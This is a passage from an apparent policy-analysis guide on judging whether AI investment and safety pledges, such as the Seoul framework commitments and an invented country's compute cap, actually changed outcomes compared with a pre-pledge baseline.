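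The Commission's €200 billion consisted of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged through a separate initiative and €50 billion that the Commission wanted to add. The total included a planned €20 billion fund for very large AI computing sites, which the Commission calls gigafactories. The Commission said in its announcement that its initial funding would come from existing EU programmes, including Digital Europe and Horizon Europe.

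That initial funding is public money already budgeted, so it adds nothing to total EU spending. It could still add to spending on AI if the programmes would otherwise have paid for something else. Suppose the Commission moves €1 billion from general digital projects to a gigafactory, and €300 million of it would have gone to AI computing anyway. The move would add €700 million to spending on AI computing and nothing to the total budget. The analyst should report the effect that the politicians' claim is about.

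Adding the French and European totals to get €309 billion would be a mistake, because a company in the private initiative could build its data centre in France, and its money could then be counted in both. Nearly all of the €150 billion has to stay in the remainder until there is a list of the companies, sites and years needed to split it properly.

### Did total investment rise above forecast?

Investment claims can be checked against national accounts, which estimate what businesses actually spend and don't depend on anyone's list. On 1 December 2026 Trump said that about $22 trillion was being invested in the United States "right now". News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026) puts all private business investment in buildings, equipment and intellectual property from January 2025 to September 2026 at $7.94 trillion.

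The US government publishes each quarter's investment at an annual rate, meaning what a full year at that pace would come to. The analyst therefore has to divide the sum of the seven quarters by four. Without that step, the total would be almost $32 trillion, and Trump's figure would look small by comparison.

The $7.94 trillion shows that $22 trillion has not been spent so far, but the money could still be promised for later years. The $7.94 trillion also includes everything that firms would have spent without Trump. To look for an effect, the analyst compares investment with a forecast made before the pledges.

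In 2025 there was little sign that investment announcements had raised total US private investment. CBS News reported that it was on course for about $5.4 trillion, up roughly $100 billion, or 2 per cent, on the same point a year earlier. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told Reuters in July that his investment forecast and the consensus were relatively unchanged despite all the announcements.

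Growth was much faster in 2026. Semblen's *Investment continues to BOOM* (2026) reproduces a White House chart showing that private fixed investment, after inflation, grew by 2.3 per cent in 2024, 3.8 per cent in 2025 and an annual rate of 8.6 per cent so far in 2026. Trump's supporters can fairly cite Richard Stern of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who predicted in July 2025 that investment would pick up later that year and in 2026. But he credited deregulation and tax cuts, which could raise investment even if no company had announced anything at the White House.

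AI probably explains a large part of the acceleration. Guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft implies that their capital spending will rise by about $314 billion in 2026. Goldman estimates that 58 per cent of AI investment in general is in the United States. If the same share applies here, the four companies would add around $180 billion there. That is about 3 per cent of all American private investment, or very roughly a third of the growth in the White House's chart. A baseline that extended the companies' earlier growth of 70 per cent a year would already include nearly all of their 2026 increase.

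The figures for manufacturing, the sector Trump links most closely to his tariffs, suggest the opposite. Spending on factory construction in the first ten months of 2026 was $143.3 billion, 21.4 per cent less than a year earlier, although this excludes machinery. Foreign direct investment roughly doubled in the first half of the year, but it includes profits that foreign companies leave in their American subsidiaries, so some of the rise may not come from new projects.

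Trade figures are another way to check the foreign pledges. When foreigners invest much more in a country than its residents invest abroad, the country normally runs a larger trade deficit. In Raw Story's *Economist torches Trump's trillion-dollar boast with White House's own receipts* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers points out that Trump is trying to shrink the deficit. The pledged investment and a smaller deficit are unlikely to happen together.

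National accounts are too coarse to show small effects in an economy as large as that of the United States. An error of 1 per cent in a forecast of $5.4 trillion is $54 billion, more than the low end of Goldman's range, $30 billion a year. The check is more useful in smaller countries. If a pledge adds €20 billion to the €300 billion a year that a country's firms would normally invest, investment will be almost 7 per cent above forecast. The analyst should save that forecast before the freeze date.

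## Testing afterwards whether a pledge changed behaviour

Statisticians have measured business investment for decades, so an analyst can compare investment after a pledge with a forecast made before it. Nobody keeps a comparable series on AI safety practice, so an analyst checking whether a safety pledge changed anything has to rely on dated documents, comparisons between firms, and what insiders wrote down or remember.

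The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a good case because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and publication is easy to date.

### Who published and when

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul. The table sorts them by when they first published a framework.

| First framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
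| Between Seoul and March 2025 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI (a draft) |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) reported that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February. The file name of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* suggests that Amazon finished it on 9 February. Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all released frameworks.

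xAI met the deadline only on a generous reading. The document that xAI (2025) dated 10 February was a draft for future models "not currently in development", and the company planned to update it within three months. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August, about three months late. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, added that xAI had never implemented the draft.

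### Before and after

The simplest test compares the same firms before and after the pledge. Three of the sixteen firms had a framework when they signed, and ten had one by March 2025. Crediting the pledge with all seven new frameworks assumes that none of the other thirteen firms would have published one without it.

The Seoul pledge probably did not cause all seven of the safety policies that companies published between the Seoul and Paris summits, because the idea was already spreading. METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and three companies adopted one in the eight months before Seoul. At that pace, about three more would have followed by the Paris summit, so the pledge would account for around four of the seven. But three adoptions are too few to estimate the pace reliably. If firms publish independently of each other, the 90 per cent interval for the expected number runs from about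 one to eight, so all seven might have appeared without the pledge.

The EU was also drafting its code of practice in those months. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comments until 15 January, less than four weeks before the Paris summit. Firms that sign the final code must give the EU's AI Office a framework. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of this pressure from that of the Seoul commitments.

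### Clustering before a deadline

Pressure that builds gradually is unlikely to make several firms act in the same week, so clustering just before a deadline is more specific evidence of a pledge's effect. At least five of the seven firms published in the first 11 days of February. If all seven had published on random days in the roughly 38 weeks between the two summits, the expected number in those 11 days would have been about 0.3.

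The Paris deadline therefore almost certainly influenced when firms published their frameworks. The coming European law explains the timing less well, because its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. It could still have made firms more willing to write a framework at all.

This test assumes that publication dates would have been spread fairly evenly without the deadline. That assumption fails when firms watch each other, because one company's announcement can prompt the next, and five frameworks may then reflect only one or two independent decisions. Firms that have already kept their promise also time announcements for summits. Google DeepMind had a framework before Seoul, but still published *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February.

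A cluster also doesn't show how many frameworks exist because of the pledge. A company that finished its framework in November might have waited until February for the publicity, in which case the pledge delayed publication. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. That could mean the deadline brought forward frameworks that firms would otherwise have published later in 2025, or that the remaining firms never intended to publish.

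Legal deadlines have since influenced publication too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, and states that it complies with that law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. An analyst who compared frameworks from 2024 and 2026 could easily credit the Seoul pledge with work that firms did for regulators.

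### Signatories against non-signatories

Comparing signatories with other firms can remove influences that affect both groups equally, such as public alarm about AI. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

effect = change among signatories − change among non-signatories

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the pledge, and that the pledge affected only the firms that signed it.

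DeepSeek and Alibaba are large developers that did not sign the pledge, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) shows no framework for either. The share of original signatories with a framework rose from 3 in 16 to 10 in 16, while the share for these two firms stayed at zero. The estimated effect of the pledge is therefore 44 percentage points.

Two non-signatories are too few for a reliable comparison. Eight of these eighteen companies had no framework of the promised kind, so even if signing made no difference, there would be an 18 per cent chance that both non-signatories were among the eight. Nationality could also explain the result. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original signatories, published no framework either.

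The result also depends on how the analyst treats companies that signed late. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list, as MLex (2025) reported. By March, Nvidia and Magic had frameworks, but the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI did not. If Nvidia or Magic wrote its framework before signing, the signature cannot have caused it. One solution is to group firms by whether they had signed in May 2024. The comparison group then has six firms, two of which published frameworks, and the estimated effect falls from 44 points to about 10.

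### Selection and spillovers

Pledges are subject to selection, because firms choose whether to sign and those already closest to compliance give up the least by signing. Amazon described the Seoul commitments as in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort" (AWSInsider, 2024).

Suppose ten of twenty developers already plan to publish a framework. Eight of these ten sign a pledge, as do two of the others, and the pledge changes nobody's plans. A year later, eight of the ten signatories have a framework, compared with two of the ten non-signatories. The pledge seems to have raised publication by 60 percentage points, although it had no effect. Difference-in-differences gives the same wrong answer, because neither group had any frameworks at the start.

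Spillovers are a pledge's effects on firms that did not sign it, and they usually make comparisons between signatories and non-signatories understate the pledge's effect. Suppose there are ten firms in each group, and two in each would have published a safety framework without the pledge. The pledge leads six more signatories to publish one, and three more non-signatories copy them. Eight signatories and five non-signatories now have frameworks, a difference of three, but the pledge added nine.

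Spillovers from the Seoul commitments are plausible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Seoul commitments and a set of Chinese industry commitments, including promises on red-teaming and transparency. If Nvidia and Magic wrote frameworks because the Seoul commitments had made them normal, the 10-point estimate is too low.

Ideas also spread through shared advisers. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework, and G42 developed its own with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Amazon and Meta joined the industry's safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. These advisers could have encouraged firms to write frameworks even without the Seoul commitments, so the pledge did not necessarily cause everything that firms copied from each other.

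Selection and spillovers push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Tracing individual decisions

With so few firms, following each decision through documents and interviews can be more informative than comparing groups. The best evidence would be something like minutes showing that managers commissioned a framework because of the Paris deadline. This approach assumes that such records exist, that the analyst can see them, and that they were written honestly.

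Public documents give some evidence of whether a pledge changed behaviour. Microsoft says its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) describes Meta's framework only as "in line with" its commitment, which would also be true of a framework Meta had planned anyway. Microsoft's wording is stronger evidence that the pledge mattered, though the company benefits from appearing to keep its word.

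Older documents help establish what each firm was doing before it signed. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked developers how they decided whether a model was safe to develop or release. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* response mentions risk-based evaluations of its Titan models. Microsoft (2023) described red-teaming and a safety board, shared with OpenAI, that reviewed frontier models before release. The Seoul pledge cannot have caused either practice. But in its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to repeat certain assessments at least every six months. If Microsoft was not already doing this, the pledge might have led to it.

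Changes in what a framework covers can also point to their cause. Microsoft's 2025 framework tracked weapons, cyber-attacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both are among the four risks that firms must cover under the EU code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Microsoft therefore probably added them more because of European law than because of the Seoul pledge.

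Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but people at leading developers know each other and attend the same meetings. If ten interviewees all credit the Seoul pledge with a change in behaviour, they may be repeating one account, so the analyst should check it against records from before the deadline.

### Whether testing changed

The evidence so far mostly concerns publication, but the commitments were also meant to change how firms test models and decide whether to release them. Five months after publishing its draft, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually provide, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI may have tested the model privately, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

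Amazon provides better evidence of a change. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes the first comprehensive evaluation of that model under Amazon's new framework. The company used automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. When it judged the model safe to release, it cited the commitments it had made at the Paris summit. To attribute this testing to the pledge, an analyst would still need to know how thoroughly Amazon had tested earlier models.

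Many safety frameworks leave firms considerable freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most firms used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and a firm can keep a promise worded that way without changing its behaviour.

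The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the Seoul commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though both had published a document by the deadline. The project assessed compliance and did not examine whether the signatories had changed their testing.

The Seoul commitments therefore appear to have influenced when firms published their frameworks, and probably led to some that would not otherwise have existed. There is much less evidence that the commitments changed firms' testing.

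### What people reported a year after the White House commitments

Reviewers faced similar difficulties in July 2024, a year after the first companies signed the White House commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg as saying that the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments. Kellogg was describing a change in Amazon's relations with governments, not in its testing.

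Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, but excluded ways of getting a model to help with misuse. The commitments explicitly mention testing whether models can copy themselves, but Meta said it did not test for this specifically. It did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, pointed out that outsiders did not know exactly what companies tested for or what they found.

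Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products, but thought they were far from good governance. Like the scores of Wang and colleagues, these were mainly judgements of how well companies had kept their promises, not of how much their behaviour had changed.

Companies know more about their own practices than outsiders do, but they have reasons to report full compliance and to credit a pledge with things they already did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) relies partly on a company survey to judge whether firms have implemented their frameworks. It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented" on the basis of their own answers, and OpenAI's as still in progress. xAI's higher rating does not show that it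 tests more carefully than OpenAI, because a company with a less demanding framework can more easily say that it has implemented most of it.

### Records a government could start now

Britain could make it much easier to test later whether the Manchester Compact changed behaviour by collecting records before governments agree the text. It could send the same questions every year to all large developers, including those unlikely to sign. The OECD's reporting scheme offers a format. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, has a publication date, a reporting period and answers to set questions. The British version should also ask when each practice began and what prompted it.

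The government should keep a dated copy of every framework and ask firms to explain each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened, and that without such explanations outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. To help account for selection effects, officials could record whom they invited to sign, who declined, and what each firm had already drafted. To help detect spillovers, they could ask non-signatories whether they had copied anything from the pledge.

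The AI Security Institute can record some changes in testing without relying on companies' accounts. For each model, it could log when it got access, how long it had to test, which version it tested, and whether the developer changed anything before release. Confidential entries would still be useful if an independent reviewer could read them later.

Britain could also assign deadlines by lot. Suppose twelve firms agree to publish the results of outside tests, and the government gives six of them a June deadline and six a December deadline. If exactly six firms have published by the end of June, the probability that all six are in the June group would be 1 in 924 if the deadlines had no effect. Drawing lots would prevent the most willing firms from choosing the earlier deadline. It would not stop firms in the December group from publishing early because the June group had, so the difference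 between the groups could understate the effect of the deadline.

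## A worked assessment of one country's pledges

Arvenia is an invented country with five AI developers, one of which trains models as large as any in the world. On 1 December 2026 its government makes the four pledges below. Every number about Arvenia is invented, but the figures for training compute and data centres elsewhere are real.

| Pledge | Position on 1 December 2026 (invented) | State control |
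|---|---|---|
| No training run will exceed 10^28 FLOP before mid-2028 | A law lets ministers refuse permission for large runs, but they have never used it | Compels |
| The country will attract $100 billion of AI investment | Companies had already announced $60 billion, and another $25 billion is routine spending | Influences |
| All developers will test their models for dangerous capabilities before release | Four of the five already do, and no law requires it | Influences |
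| A new safety institute will have $50 million a year | Parliament had already allocated $40 million | Acts |

Nobody had mentioned the pledges in public before 1 December, so that is the freeze date, and the baseline includes every policy that Arvenia had adopted by then. The analyst looked for draft bills and strategies that might have led to the same results and found none, so adding announced intentions would not change the baseline. The effects are forecasts, which assume that Arvenia keeps its pledges but allow for some of the investment never arriving.

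### The cap on training compute

The baseline is the size the leading developer's largest training run would have reached by mid-2028. To project it, the analyst needs a starting run and a growth rate. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025) as the largest known run. But Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports a newer Epoch AI estimate of almost 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

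| Yearly growth | Largest run in mid-2028, starting from Grok 4 | Starting from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.78 × 10^28 | 0.54 × 10^28 |
| 4× | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 5× | 6.3 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| 6× | 10.8 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

If the largest run keeps growing at the usual 5 times a year, starting from Grok 4, the cap cuts it to less than a sixth of its uncapped size. If growth slows to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, the cap has no effect. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the cap cuts the largest run by less than half even at the usual growth rate.

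The newer model is the better starting point because a 22-month projection leaves less time for errors to compound than a three-year one. It also corrects for a shortfall, since fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than three times the estimate for Astra. The shortfall may not mean a lasting slowdown, because record training runs have always come irregularly. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, for example, and expected GPT-6 to use more than either.

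Starting from Astra, the cap restrains the developer only if its largest run grows more than about 3.5-fold a year. The evidence on this is mixed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest run grew at the same rate, it would reach 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2028, just under the cap. Company spending suggests faster growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys better chips every year. But both companies need much of that compute to serve customers and run experiments.

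Data centre plans help check the highest projections. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that is 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP a month. The whole site could exceed Arvenia's cap in a little over two months, but would need 14 months to reach 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer could go faster by combining sites or using less precise arithmetic, so the larger figures are possible but a poor central estimate.

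The calculation also assumes that Arvenia's developer uses as much training compute as the largest known run. Some leading models used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. If Arvenia's developer had started from 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, even sixfold growth would take it to only about a quarter of the cap.

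The baseline should also include the developer's own decisions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a large training run until January 2027. If Arvenia's developer had decided before the freeze date to delay its next runs by six months (an invented figure), its largest run in mid-2028 would be about 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming fivefold growth from Astra, and the cap would have no effect. The same commenter suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing models further, which a cap on single runs might not cover.

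Ministers already had the power to refuse large training runs, but no record suggests that they planned to use it, so any effect of the cap can be attributed to the pledge. That effect might be only local, because the developer could rent computing power abroad and train the same model there.

The baseline ranges from 0.54 × 10^28 to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the effect ranges from no reduction to a 2.7-fold reduction. Using the older starting point would raise the upper end of the effect to almost 11-fold. The most important assumption is how fast the developer's largest training run would have grown.

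### The $100 billion of investment

Subtracting the $60 billion that companies had announced and the $25 billion of routine spending leaves $15 billion. Suppose the $15 billion is for three data centres costing $5 billion each, and each has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. The expected spending is then $7.5 billion.

Some of that money might have come without the pledge. If each data centre that goes ahead had a one-in-three chance of doing so anyway, the expected effect falls to $5 billion. The baseline for the projects on the government's list is between $85 billion and $100 billion, and the additional effect is between zero and $15 billion.

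The most important assumption is how much of the $15 billion companies will spend because of the pledge. The estimate of routine spending matters almost as much. If it were $20 billion instead of $25 billion, the amount left after subtracting it would rise from $15 billion to $20 billion. The analyst should ask companies for several years of accounts before settling on an estimate.

The estimate leaves out any effect the pledge had on the older projects' chances of going ahead, because none of the invented records mention a project in trouble. The government might object that its pledge improved those chances too.

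### Testing before release

Four of Arvenia's five developers already test their models before release. If, without the pledge, those four would have continued and the fifth would not have started, the baseline is four developers and the pledge adds one. If one of the four would instead have stopped, the baseline is three and the pledge adds two. If all five would have tested anyway, the pledge adds none.

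Real companies are doing more testing even though no national pledge requires it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Customers and rivals might push Arvenia's fifth developer to do more testing too.

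On the freeze date, though, that developer had neither testing staff nor a contract with an outside tester. The analyst therefore puts the chance that it would have started testing without the pledge at no more than 30 per cent. Even if the other four would all have kept testing, there is at least a 70 per cent chance that the pledge adds something. If each of the four had a 10 per cent chance of stopping, and all five developers decided independently, that figure would rise to 80 per cent.

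The baseline is therefore three to five developers, and the pledge's effect is zero to two, depending mainly on what the fifth developer would have done without it. This count doesn't measure how thorough the tests are, so the analyst should also report how many tested models and hours of testing the pledge added.

### The safety institute

The institute already had $40 million of its $50 million, so the simplest estimate of the pledge's effect is $10 million a year. But Arvenian agencies often get up to 10 per cent more in their next budget, which could have raised the institute's budget to $44 million without a pledge. The baseline is therefore $40 million to $44 million, and the effect is $6 million to $10 million a year.

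This is the easiest of the four estimates because the government controls the money and the budget has a date. The most important assumption is that the extra money does not come out of other safety work, such as university research.

### Turning ranges into verdicts

Most readers want a conclusion in words as well as a range, so the analyst has to decide how large an effect must be to count. For Arvenia's investment and institute, a tenth of the amount pledged is a reasonable threshold. For testing, the threshold is one developer, and for the cap it is a 10% cut in the size of the largest run. These choices are somewhat arbitrary, so the analyst should make them before calculating any effects.

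| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Clearly additional | The effect reaches the threshold under every plausible baseline |
| Probably additional | The chance that it does is at least two in three |
| Cannot be told | The chance is between one in three and two in three, or reasonable assumptions lead to different verdicts |
| Probably not additional | The chance is one in three or less |

Applied to Arvenia, the rules give these results:

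| Pledge | Baseline | Additional effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 0.54 to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | No cut to a 2.7-fold cut | Cannot be told |
| Investment (invented) | $85–100 billion | $0–15 billion | Probably not additional |
| Testing (invented) | 3–5 developers | 0–2 developers | Probably additional |
| Institute (invented) | $40–44 million a year | $6–10 million a year | Clearly additional |

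The cap is the hardest pledge to judge. An analyst who gives the usual growth rate a 70 per cent chance of continuing would say the cap is probably additional, while one who puts more weight on the slow growth since Grok 4 might give it even odds. Both can defend their view with public data, so the verdict is "cannot be told". The developer could largely settle the question by telling the analyst, in confidence, how large its latest run was and what it had planned next.

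The verdict on investment depends on the $10 billion threshold, which the pledge's effect reaches only if at least two of the three data centres are additional. Each has a one-in-three chance of being additional, meaning that it goes ahead and would not have done so without the pledge. If the three are independent, the chance that at least two are additional is about 26 per cent. If all three depend on one company's decision, the chance is one third, which only just fits the rule. The verdict may look harsh, since companies could still spend billions because of the pledge. With a $5 billion threshold, the pledge would probably count as additional in the independent case, so the analyst should publish the threshold next to the verdict.

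### Why the results should not become one score

The pledges' effects cannot be added together because they are measured in FLOP, dollars and developers. Adding only the two effects measured in dollars would also mislead, because the expected $5 billion of new investment is 500 times the institute's extra $10 million and the institute would hardly affect the total. Expressing each effect as a share of its pledge puts the institute first, at up to 20 per cent against 5 per cent for the investment, but this does not show which pledge did more good either.

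Some of the effects also work against each other, because the cap is meant to restrain large training runs while new investment pays for the chips they need. At the prices projected for late 2027, $5 billion of data centre spending would buy computing power equal to about 475,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. A score that gave Arvenia points for both pledges would count both slower and faster AI development as success.

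Scoring each verdict from zero to three avoids having to combine different units, but it hides the uncertainty. Arvenia would get three points for the institute, two for testing, one for the cap and none for investment, or six out of twelve. A country with two clearly additional pledges and two that were probably not additional would also get six. The cap's single point would also be misleading, because a pledge rated "cannot be told" may have a very large effect. Governments could raise their scores by adding small promises that are easy to fund.

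Measuring AI models themselves presents a similar difficulty. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A model can therefore gain abilities in that later training without any change in its pretraining loss.

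Comparing the same pledge across countries is more useful than giving each country a single score. If three governments have each promised to fund a safety institute, a reader can compare how much money each one added. The best argument for a single score is that people will compare countries anyway, and a careful score might be better than one made up by a newspaper. Anyone who still wants a total after comparing individual pledges can choose the weights and justify them publicly.

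### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Most bad assessments look quite orderly, so it helps to know where the mistakes leave traces.

- **Treating a kept promise as an effect.** The assessment reports that the institute received its $50 million but never mentions the $40 million it already had. There may be no baseline figure at all.
- **Choosing the baseline after seeing the result.** The document has no freeze date, or the freeze date is later than some of the results.
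- **Starting from an old record.** The last data point is well over a year older than the pledge. In Arvenia's case, using Grok 4 turns a cut of less than half into a more than sixfold one.
- **Using only one growth rate.** The effect appears as a single precise number several years ahead. If there is a range, it covers errors in fitting the old trend but not a change in the trend.
- **Repeating the headline total.** The estimated effect is a round number that also appears in the government's press release.
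- **Recording missing evidence as missing practice.** Several developers have a baseline of zero, and the source for each is only that nobody found a public document.
- **Assuming that good practice would have lasted.** Every pledge to continue something gets an effect of zero, and the assessment never asks whether a firm might have stopped.
- **Changing what is counted.** The baseline covers developers but the result covers models, or one is national and the other worldwide. The labels usually give this away before the numbers do.
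- **Confusing a legal power with a plan to use it.** The assessment cites the law that lets ministers block a training run but gives no evidence about whether they would have done so without the pledge.

An assessment that finds a positive effect for every pledge on a long list is also suspect. A careful analyst will usually find at least one pledge that repeats existing plans and at least one that replaces work that would have gone better without the pledge.
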